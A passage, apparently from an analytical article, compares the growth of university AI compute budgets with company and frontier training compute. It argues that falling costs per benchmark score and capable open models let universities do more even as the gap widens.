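| What the university keeps pace with | Compute growth per year | Spending growth per year | Budget after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey's company rate | 78% | 19% | $12 million |
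| The AI chip market | 150% | 68% | $67 million |
| The leading company machines | 170% | 81% | $98 million |
| The largest training runs | 320% | 182% | $890 million |

Keeping the lag constant (last row) would cost much more than keeping the ratio to company machines constant, because developers have also been training for longer and devoting more of their compute to a single run. A few rich universities could match the survey's growth rate for company machines for five years, but none could plausibly keep up with the largest training runs.

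The problem looks manageable at the survey's rates but hopeless at Epoch AI's, which are closer to what companies have built. A university that budgets by the survey's figure would probably fall behind on AI compute even if it met its target every year.

### How can universities fall behind and still do more?

The work a university can do depends on its own compute and on how much each task requires, not on the ratio between its compute and that of companies. After five years on a constant budget, a university could run 7.3 times as many of the same experiments, however much compute companies had added.

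A given level of AI ability also gets cheaper over time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

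One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. A researcher with $1,000 could have bought about 3,300 answers of that quality from the older model and 2.5 million from the newer one.

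Other estimates of the decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. The decline also slows over time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first achieved, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

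Even 4.7-fold a year is much faster than the 1.49-fold improvement in chips, so most of the gain must come from other sources, such as more efficient models and lower profit margins. Some prices may also be below cost, because investors are covering the losses of several AI companies, and those prices could rise. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A research project may need repeated attempts and people to check the results, and their time isn't getting cheaper.

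Researchers who run models on their own chips benefit too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough for a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A student with one gaming GPU could use a model about as good on those measures as the previous year's best, while Harvard's whole cluster could only train a model with as much compute as one from 2022. The lag in use will stay this short only if companies keep releasing strong open models.

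Newer chips also help more with running AI agents, which take many steps to finish a task, than you would expect from their speed, because this work depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. A university that replaces old chips with new ones should get some of this extra gain.

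The widening gap matters most for research that needs more compute as the largest models grow. A historian who wants a model to read a fixed archive will find the work cheaper every year, but a researcher testing a training method meant for the largest models will have to extrapolate further. If the largest runs grow 4.2-fold a year and the researcher's compute grows 1.49-fold, the ratio of the real run's compute to the test's grows 2.8-fold a year, or more than sixtyfold in four years.
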